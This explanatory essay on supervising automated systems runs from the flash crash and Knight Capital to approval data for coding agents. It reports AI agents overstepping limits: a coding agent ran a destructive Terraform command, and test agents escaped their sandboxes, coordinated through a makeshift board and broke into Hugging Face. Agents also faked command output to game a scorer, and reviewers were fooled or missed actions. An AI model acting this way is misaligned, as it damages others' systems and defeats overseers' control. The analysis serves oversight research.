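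The program's sales mattered because few buyers were waiting. By 2:45:28, the order book, the exchange's list of unfilled orders, held offers to buy fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts in total, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. At its average pace up to then, the program alone could have filled those orders in 23 seconds.

In *The flash crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) suggest one reason for the shortage. Normally, if the E-mini becomes cheaper than the shares it represents, traders buy the E-mini and sell the shares, which brings in buyers from another market. They found suggestive evidence that this trading between the markets broke down, leaving the seller dependent on buyers within the E-mini market.

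The CFTC later named another suspect in the crash, Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader based in London. It charged him with "spoofing", which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone accepts (CFTC, 2015). The complaint describes a program that typically placed four to six very large sell orders at once, each at a different price, which could make other traders think that many people wanted to sell. In 2016 a court ordered Sarao to pay more than $38 million, and the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) records that he admitted creating artificial prices on several days, including May 6.

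Sarao was charged in 2015 with contributing to the conditions behind the crash, not with causing it. Aldrich and colleagues tested how much such orders could affect prices by comparing the order book with price changes over 34 days. Adding 2,400 sell contracts at Sarao's typical distances from the current price was associated with a fall of at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a per cent) in the next five seconds. The market fell by about 500 basis points in the crash. They concluded that spoofing was very unlikely to have caused the crash, though they could not rule out that some programs had reacted to the fake orders and stopped buying.

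Aldrich and colleagues found the official explanation consistent with the data. But nobody can rerun the afternoon with a slower seller, and researchers do not have the code of the other programs that were trading. The records show that the program's selling rate followed volume, that the fast traders held very little of what they bought, and that buyers had almost disappeared by 2:45. They don't give a value for m, so nobody can say whether the volume loop on its own was close to runaway growth.

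### The five-second pause

The exchange pauses trading using software that checks for gaps in the order book. Many traders leave "stop orders", which become active when the price reaches a set level, so one fall can trigger sales that cause the next. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the software halts trading for five seconds if a chain of these orders would otherwise move the E-mini price more than six index points, about half a per cent at the time. During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place. The exchange then sets a new starting price by auction, as it does at the beginning of each day.

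The five-second pause had little effect on sales under the 9 per cent rule because it removed only about a twelfth of a minute's trading volume. The program then sold faster than before. CME Group credits the pause with the recovery. If it helped, it probably did so by interrupting the cycle of falling prices and forced sales while new buyers entered the order book. Five seconds is hardly long enough for a person to assess a market, so many of the new orders probably came from other programs.

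The timing supports CME Group, since prices turned almost as soon as trading resumed, but traders also gained a way to identify old prices at about the same time. Aldrich and colleagues found that, close to the start of the crash, one of the public data feeds began reporting out-of-date prices for a large fund that tracks the S&P 500. When the delay reached 90 seconds, shortly after the pause, the late trades began to be marked as late. Traders may have stopped buying because they could not trust the prices they saw, and returned when they could tell which ones were old. Aldrich and colleagues left open which event mattered more, or whether the pause made the correction possible.

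A person would have had trouble doing the same job. The mutual fund's staff had ten minutes between the start of the sale and the steep fall, long enough to switch off a program. But until about 2:42 the E-mini followed much the same path as in the same hour on August 9, 2011, another tense day, when it did not crash. Once the difference was visible, the staff had less than four minutes left to act.

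The software's narrow task also limited what it could prevent. It reacted to sudden gaps, so the E-mini fell by nearly 5 per cent in small steps before it paused trading. It also covered only the E-mini. In the twenty minutes from 2:40, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 prices. The one-cent Accenture trade came more than three minutes after the pause ended. CME Group asked regulators to require similar pauses in all the connected markets.

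### Knight Capital and the missing count

A program can also go out of control because it receives too little feedback. Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million this way on August 1, 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router took a customer's order, split it into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old part of its code counted the shares already bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using that code in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counting step to an earlier point in the router and did not retest the old code, which could no longer detect when an order was complete.

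In July 2012 a technician missed one of the router's eight servers when installing new code. The new code used a setting that had once switched on the old code. When customers' orders with that setting arrived on August 1, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran the old code and kept sending orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

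Knight's router produced more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. In control terms, the old code was now open-loop. The mutual fund's program measured the market every minute and stopped at a set total, a stopping condition that Knight's router had lost.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that named the router and the old code, but the firm had not designed these as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior employees saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts. Their monitoring tool did not show the account's limit, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so the employees could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

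While the technology team looked for the cause, the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. New customer orders then activated the old code on those servers too. The correction came late and spread the fault from one server to all eight, although undoing the latest change is often a sensible response to a software fault.

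The SEC faulted Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system and no means of halting the router automatically when its output was abnormal. With either, Knight could have stopped the router before diagnosing the fault. SEC (2013) reports that Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under a rule requiring brokers to control such risks.

### What an automatic interrupter depends on

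Knight's account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the router. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. On average, the position grew by $2 million in less than a second. An automatic cut-off could have acted on the limit before anyone had read the figure on a screen. Every minute of human delay allowed about 90,000 more trades.

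Such a cut-off works only if someone can say in advance which quantity to watch and what value is abnormal. In trading, prices, positions and order counts are already numbers. The SEC suggests comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which would have exposed the fault without anyone understanding the old code. Choosing the right quantity is still difficult. The mutual fund's program tracked volume, which rose as the crash developed, whereas a limit based on price or the number of waiting buyers would have slowed the program down.

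The system also needs a safe state to pause in. The exchange had one, because a few seconds without trades did little harm and the opening auction was a tested way to restart. Disconnecting Knight's router would have been safe for the market at any point, but the firm would still have held the shares it had already bought and owed the shares it had sold without owning.

The same two conditions apply to an automatic shutdown for AI agents. A harness can count an agent's commands or its spending, but neither was unusual for the agent that sent a message to the wrong person. Some tasks also have no good place to stop. If a harness halts an agent halfway through moving a database, the data may be split between the old and new locations, and a person has to work out which copy to trust before anyone can use it.

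## Approving and interrupting coding agents in daily use

Damage to a software project is harder to quantify than a trading loss, so coding agents have mostly relied on their users to supervise them. The usual arrangements involve the user at different points in the loop.

| Arrangement | Where the user stands | What the user can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | Between the model's request and the harness that runs it | Any action, before it takes effect |
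| Approving risky actions only | At the same point, but only for actions that a rule or a second model picks out | The actions picked out |
| Watching and interrupting | Beside the loop, seeing actions as they happen | Later actions, but usually not the one that raised the alarm |
| Reviewing finished work | After the loop has ended | Use of the result, but not side effects along the way |

When a user must approve every action, the agent can only suggest what to do. A user who reviews only the finished work can discard a bad patch but cannot recall an email that the agent sent while writing it.

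Products often combine these arrangements. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences. It also requires the user to keep watching on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can let a person refuse a proposed action or change its details before it runs.

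Developers can also supervise an agent before it starts work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at Microsoft. Besides monitoring agents and reviewing their work, the developers restricted agents in advance and worked out plans with them, which in control terms sets the target instead of correcting the result.

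An interruption is reliable only if it stops the harness, because an instruction in the chat only adds to the agent's context. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop.

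### A deleted course database

On the evening of February 26, 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was moving a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, with Claude Code's help. He described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. The agent was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written description and keeps a "state file" of what it manages. That file was still on Grigorev's old computer. He had also put the new site in the same setup as an existing platform for online courses to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude had advised keeping them separate.

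Grigorev first noticed a problem when the agent was creating a long list of resources that should already have existed. He stopped it and asked why. Terraform had treated the account as empty because the state file was missing. He cancelled the command, but it had already created some duplicates. He told the agent to find and delete only the duplicates, and meanwhile copied the Terraform folder from his old computer.

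The agent unpacked that folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the course platform. Grigorev didn't notice. The agent then reported that it could not finish the job with individual deletions and would use Terraform's "destroy" command, because Terraform had created the resources. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it run. At about 11 pm the command deleted the platform's servers, network, automatic backups and database, which held two and a half years of coursework. Grigorev found out when he checked the course site and it was down.

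Grigorev could interrupt the agent and had done so an hour or less before. The second time, he had time to read the agent's announcement and agreed with it, but he could not see what the command would delete. With the newer state file, "destroy" would probably have removed only the duplicates, and the command looked the same with the old file. He would probably have approved it if the harness had asked. Terraform normally lists what it will delete and waits for confirmation, but this command ran with automatic approval, which skips the wait.

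Fortune (2026) traced the loss to the setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake alone produced only duplicates. The cleanup became dangerous once Grigorev supplied the missing file, a sensible correction that made the fault worse, as happened at Knight Capital.

AWS support found a copy of the database that Grigorev could not see from his own account, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows. Claude Code now only writes Terraform plans for Grigorev, who reads them and runs the commands himself. He also keeps backups that Terraform does not manage, and a program tests every night that one of them can be restored. The backups protect the data even if he misreads a plan.

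### How often people approve and interrupt

The largest body of data on ordinary supervision comes from Anthropic, which can measure how people use Claude Code. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers interactive sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from 5 to about 9 per cent of turns, where a turn lasts from the user's prompt until the agent stops.

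*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford, provides an independent comparison. It covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who chose to publish their logs. The figures below from both sources are for Claude Code.

| Measure | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| Length exceeded by one turn in a thousand | Over 45 minutes at its peak in January 2026 | 55 minutes |
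| Turns that the user interrupts | 5 to 9% | 3.5 to 5.2% |

Users seem to correct agents mostly between turns. Baumann and colleagues, who used a language model to classify prompts, found that about 46 per cent corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. That is roughly ten times the share of turns that users interrupted. The share of such prompts was similar when the agent wrote nearly all the code.

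Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. In logs published by open-source developers, Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3 per cent of turns, less often than users interrupted it. These developers may work differently from other users, but nobody has explained the difference between the findings. How often an agent asks matters because one that asks at the right moment does not depend on the user to notice a problem.

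Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that each prompt set off around 10 actions on average and sometimes more than 100. Users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do it. If an agent takes ten actions in 45 seconds, it will take about four more before a user who needs 20 seconds to react can interrupt it.

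Jellyfish's *AI Agent Autonomy*, based on data from the company's customers, found that in 83 per cent of the longest turns, the user was active for at most 30 per cent of the time. But some of the agents were idle too. One ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated tests and other checks to finish.

Approval prompts rarely stop an agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of them, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips them. By June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which can do almost anything a shell command can.

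People do not always review finished work either. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 sets of agent-written changes merged into fairly prominent projects in May and June 2026, and found that 44 per cent had no human reviewer on GitHub. The sample is small, and the figure does not account for checks by the person who ran the agent.

### Inattention or a change of method

In February 2026, Anthropic used its data to argue that experienced users were moving from approving steps to monitoring the agent and interrupting when it mattered. In August, it again drew on its data to argue that many users were approving prompts by reflex. Both may be true, since a person can approve prompts without thinking and still step in when the work visibly goes wrong.

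A high approval rate does not by itself show that reviewers are inattentive. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9 per cent of requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex approves 99.1 per cent of real requests, a higher share than Claude Code's users approve, but still caught 90 per cent of the overeager actions in an artificial test.

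Claude Code's users also reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual actions. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to disagree with.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of good monitoring than it first seems. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so a user who turns the prompts off will interrupt more often even without paying more attention. The comparison also covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025. To reach 750 sessions by the following February, a user had to average about five a day, and people who use an agent that heavily may have worked differently from the start.

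Users also interrupt mostly for mundane reasons. When Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 per cent supplied missing context or corrections, 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent happened because the user already had enough help. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but the data do not separate these from the rest.

People may also intervene less because the agent's work has improved. Among Anthropic staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Usage data cannot show which dangerous actions people overlooked, so measuring that requires experiments in which the researchers know where the errors are.

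### Whether people notice the errors

For the August study, a research company hired 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers had none of their own data at stake, so they may have been less careful than someone like Grigorev. But the decline within sessions is what one would expect if repeated prompts wear down attention.

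People did better in Yan's experiment, which had fewer prompts and plainer descriptions. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 60 per cent of the seven. A group that first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action blocked 40 per cent. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excess actions they were asked about.

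Not all of those approvals were mistakes. Most participants in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Yan had counted this action as excessive, but many travellers might welcome it. The rules still gave little protection, because an "ask" rule only postpones the decision.

Reviewing finished code is harder, since the reviewer has to find the problem as well as judge it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short tasks each with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a defect that passed the supplied checks, although the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they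 fixed the defect and 5.8 on the others.

A visible failure made people more alert, but apparently only briefly. Participants fixed half of the hidden defects that came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, though the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. Successful reviewers also spent more of their time without typing, probably because they were reading. Logs of clicks and messages may therefore not record the most useful part of supervision.

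*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people missed small but important errors in a step-by-step account of an agent's work. A new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not make them meaningfully more accurate. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues often treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct, even though an agent's own tests can pass while bugs remain.

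In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called such difficulties "ironies of automation". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises her argument that the more a system can do, the more its operators lose the skill and awareness they need when it fails. The paper applies this to agents, whose users must judge long streams of technical detail about work they no longer do themselves.

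The recent experiments support the argument's claim about attention but were too short to measure loss of skill. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, however, beginners in Python fixed 17 per cent of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. If the pattern holds, people who stop programming because agents do it for them will become worse at catching the agents' errors, and practice with agents will not make up for it.

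### Automatic reviewers

Companies have responded by giving much of the approval work to a second model. In Claude Code's "auto mode", harmless actions such as reading files go ahead at once. For most others, the second model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, then allows or blocks the latest one before the harness runs it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the second model does not see the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. Codex runs most actions inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and a second model judges requests to go outside it.

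When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent can try another, possibly worse one. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the reviewer blocked the attempt. In an earlier incident, an agent that could not log in began searching for access keys belonging to other people or other tasks. Claude Code's refusal messages therefore include an instruction to look for a safer route and not to evade the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness prompts the user.

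The table shows the share of dangerous actions that each reviewer let through. The tests differ in difficulty, so only the two rows for the testers' commands are directly comparable.

| Reviewer | Test | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's reviewer | 52 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions | 17% |
| Claude Code's reviewer | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Claude Code's reviewer | The dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% |
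| The human testers | The same commands | 86% |
| Codex's reviewer | Artificial cases of overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Codex's reviewer | Artificial attacks using planted instructions | 0.7% |

False alarms were rare, at 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions for Claude Code. The 17 per cent figure comes from the most realistic test of overeager agents, but that test had only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but interpreted the user's permission too broadly. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed changes does not clearly authorise overwriting a project's history. Grigorev's request to delete the duplicates might have caused the same mistake.

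Unclear instructions can raise the miss rate much further. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test in which Claude Code's reviewer missed 81 per cent of the risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Many of the missed actions were edits to project files, which the reviewer does not check. Real requests are often vague too, but the everyday error rate cannot be estimated from ambiguous cases alone.

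Results from real use tentatively favour the automatic reviewer. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. However, a model graded the harm, and the two groups may have been doing different work because users chose their own mode. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. It made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026, but still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

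An automatic reviewer also checks only part of what an agent does. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its purpose could make a harmless-looking request, or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions. Their testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

The user's role becomes much smaller. Trębacz and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's own use in which 720 of 10,000 actions needed permission to leave the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found another way in four of those seven cases, which left three questions for a person. People may give three questions more thought than 720, but they will have followed less of the work that led to them. In Yan's experiment, a model decided which actions to refer to the users in one group. It referred all seven excess actions, and the users approved 46 per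 cent of them.

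## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Codex sends its riskier requests to an automatic reviewer. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran other agents without one because it wanted to measure their full ability to attack software. It relied instead on cutting them off from the internet and from one another. In July, some of the agents got past both barriers and, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

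The test was ExploitGym, which gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data called a flag. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the intrusion involved the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other things. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) attributes about 95 per cent of the agents involved to the research model. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

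### A message board that nobody designed

OpenAI gave each agent its own sandbox and no way to contact the others, but all of them could fetch software from a shared store called Artifactory. On May 12, during training, an agent lacked a file it needed for its task. It reasoned that another agent might have the file and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents exploring the store began finding similar notes and adding their own. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login, so they did not have to break in to do this.

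Each agent already had a closed loop with its own sandbox. The store joined these loops because agents could read one another's notes and receive replies while they were still working. An agent's notes could influence the others even after its run had ended.

Such a feedback path can greatly raise a group's chance of success, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a break-in requires three discoveries and that each agent has an independent 1 per cent chance of making each one. An agent working alone has a one-in-a-million chance of making all three, so the chance that any of 1,200 isolated agents succeeds is about 0.12 per cent. If the agents share what they find, only one of them needs to make each discovery. The chance that at least one of the 1,200 makes a given discovery is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or more than 99.999 per cent, so the group will almost certainly have all three.

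The intrusion followed a similar pattern. On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and a second agent reproduced the method and shared it. That afternoon, a third agent ran its own commands there. In under 13 hours, the agents went from controlling one process to having administrator access to several groups of servers.

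The calculation overstates the advantage because it assumes that sharing takes no effort. The real agents duplicated work, overwrote one another's files and ignored requests to pause. Wijk and colleagues could not determine how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

The damage was limited. The agents downloaded four private code repositories and collected many internal credentials. But the only customer content they read was five datasets apparently linked to ExploitGym or a related test, according to Hugging Face's own timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

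### How failure drove the search

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Many of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible, since ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30 to 40 per cent of all tasks, the agent cannot retrieve the flag through the flaw it has to use.

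When an agent's task is impossible, the error persists and the agent keeps trying to reduce it, like a cruise control on a hill too steep for the engine. The cruise control can only open the throttle to its maximum, but an agent can look for a different kind of action. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task and turned to forbidden methods more often as they went on.

Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning effort. Time alone could account for part of this. For example, if an agent had a 2 per cent chance of finding the board in any hour, its chance of finding it would be 4 per cent if it solved its task in two hours, and 64 per cent if it failed for 50 hours. But the agents' written reasoning suggests that failure also changed what they were willing to do. One acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond its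 task, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Much of this effort was unnecessary. Within hours of starting the July message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking the program. They could have submitted these flags and passed, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they had obtained them. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

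A single test submission would have exposed the mistake, but an agent's run ended when it submitted, so none saw a score. Some agents tried to create this missing feedback by setting up programs, before they submitted, to send information about the scoring to the board after their runs ended. A few of these messages got through, but even the most informative one contained only the beginning of the command that started the scorer, and the agents' false belief persisted.

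### Who took part and who declined

Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main July message board, out of at least tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Those 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Hugging Face inferred from its own logs that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that most wanted to find out how the scorer worked. They examined 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when it gained the most participants. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, so the two motives often overlapped. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30, so Hugging Face's inference was partly right.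 Some agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and joined hoping to find something useful to the group.

The agents on the board developed a division of labour. On July 9, the agent that had started it handed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents also sacrificed their own chances of success for the group, for example by running experiments that were likely to destroy the program they had to attack.

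The agents adopted rules for stopping one another, using words such as HOLD and VETO. One agent asked for consent before emailing the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent obeyed. In another case, an agent announced that it would take a risky step unless somebody objected, waited about 40 seconds and then took it.

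The same influence could remove an agent's doubts. One agent paused because running code on Hugging Face's servers would be unauthorised. A second agent wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline, and the first continued as though it now had permission.

Some agents refused to join the attack. OpenAI quotes one that saw others attacking Hugging Face and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." But of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined it. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely changed what they did.

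No agent alerted a person. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some decided that reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it. An agent could reach hundreds of other agents through the board, but had no obvious way to contact the staff running the test.

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check their findings about motives in detail, so these are less reliable than their counts of agents and messages. They had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied on AI agents to do much of the reading. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the incident, and they could not rule out that it made mistakes or misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

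### What people knew and when

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI, and the times are in UTC.

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used the first message board and reached the internet | An internal OpenAI team observed an agent doing both |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator access to the store | Responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
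| July 4–5 | Overloaded the store until it failed | Responders found signs of a break-in, took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| July 6–7 | Lost the old board and began new runs | OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed the tests |
| July 8 | Reached the internet again and started a new board | No OpenAI response |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access on July 13 |
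| July 16–17 | Continued to attack OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion; OpenAI asked whether its own data were affected |
| July 19 | Gained control of a group of OpenAI's research servers | OpenAI received an alert at 12:03 and began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| July 20–21 | – | OpenAI connected the two incidents and announced its involvement |

The June 27 alert shows that noticing a problem is only one part of the human delay. The responders knew which test was involved and how its agents were communicating. They could have stopped the run but chose not to. The people who led the response on July 5, after the store had failed, treated the episode as a security flaw and repaired the flaw. They did not know about the message board or understand what the communication meant, although others at OpenAI had seen it in May and June.

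On July 19, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert.

Hugging Face also had warning signs from several of its security systems during the intrusion, but according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), staff did not see the attack as a whole because the signals were not properly combined or ranked by urgency. The agents spread through the company's systems over a weekend. An AI-assisted system eventually detected them, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

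Hugging Face then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 logged events in hours, rather than the days it would normally have taken. Commercial models had refused the work because the logs were full of attack commands, so the company ran an openly available model on its own computers. How quickly people supervising agents at this scale can understand an incident may depend on having another AI system that will analyse the logs.

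Supervisors also depend on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had faked the output of a command. These were small tests meant to fool the scorer, not a person. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see, but the fake output did appear in the transcripts it gave to Wijk and colleagues. More extensive tampering could also have hidden the agents' actions from people.

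### Was the second board a form of compensation?

OpenAI's repair removed the board and blocked the known routes to the internet. Less than three days after the new store came online, agents again had a board and a route to the internet. From outside, this looks like a controller compensating for a disturbance, as the cruise control does when a person pulls on the rope.

OpenAI had erased the old messages, and the agents of July 8 began with fresh contexts and did not set out to restore anything. The agent that started the main board was looking for information about its task when it discovered that it could create folders in the store. It tried this several times to see whether creating folders could be useful. It realised only about seven hours later, after deciding that its task was impossible, that other agents could read the folder names, and it then asked them for help.

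No agent was therefore acting to keep a message board in existence, as a cruise control acts to keep a car's speed steady. But the target had stayed the same. The new agents had to solve the same kinds of task, many of them impossible, with access to the same kind of shared store. Likewise, a second car with the same cruise control will open its throttle on the same hill without any information about the first car.

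OpenAI says it trained the research model while agents could communicate through the store and use it to reach the internet. It thinks this training probably made the second board more likely. Rebuilding the store erased the first board's messages but did not change the model's weights. If the model had learned during training to look for such routes, the rebuild left part of the cause in place. Giving the same tasks to a version of the model trained without that access would test this.

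The agents reacted to later blocks in different ways. When Hugging Face revoked their access on July 13, one agent considered creating new credentials. Another thought the error meant the service was overloaded and planned to wait for it to recover. A third posted on the board that its line of work could not continue. Only the first reaction resembles compensation. The second shows that an agent can mistake a person's decision for an ordinary fault.

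Stopping the runs had a clearer effect. At about 01:30 on July 12, many agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Activity on the board then fell sharply, more than a day before Hugging Face closed its systems to the agents. Wijk and colleagues do not know why the agents stopped, but they suspect that an outside process ended the runs.

A run's effects remain in the environment even after the run ends. On July 19, agents built on a different research model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. To break that feedback path, OpenAI would have had to stop the agents and also clean the store.

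### What a half-hour limit allows

Since the intrusion, OpenAI has set a target of notifying staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, on-call staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, the first at 02:28 on July 9 and the last at 14:14 on July 13. They averaged roughly 163 an hour over those 108 hours. At that rate, a half-hour delay would allow about 80 actions. The busiest day was July 11, with 7,677 actions by noze's count.

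| Period | Actions per hour | In 30 minutes | In 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole intrusion | 163 | 82 | 163 |
| July 11 | 320 | 160 | 320 |

The last column applies if notification takes the full 30 minutes and the decision takes another 30. The totals cover all the agents but include only actions that Hugging Face could reconstruct. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed, so 80 actions might do no harm.

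At 04:38 on July 11, an agent first got one of Hugging Face's servers to reveal internal information. By 05:04, 26 minutes later, credentials for Hugging Face's live systems were on the message board. A pause half an hour after the first success would have been too late to keep those credentials from other agents, but it would still have come about 11 hours before an agent first ran commands on the servers, and so could have prevented most of the intrusion.

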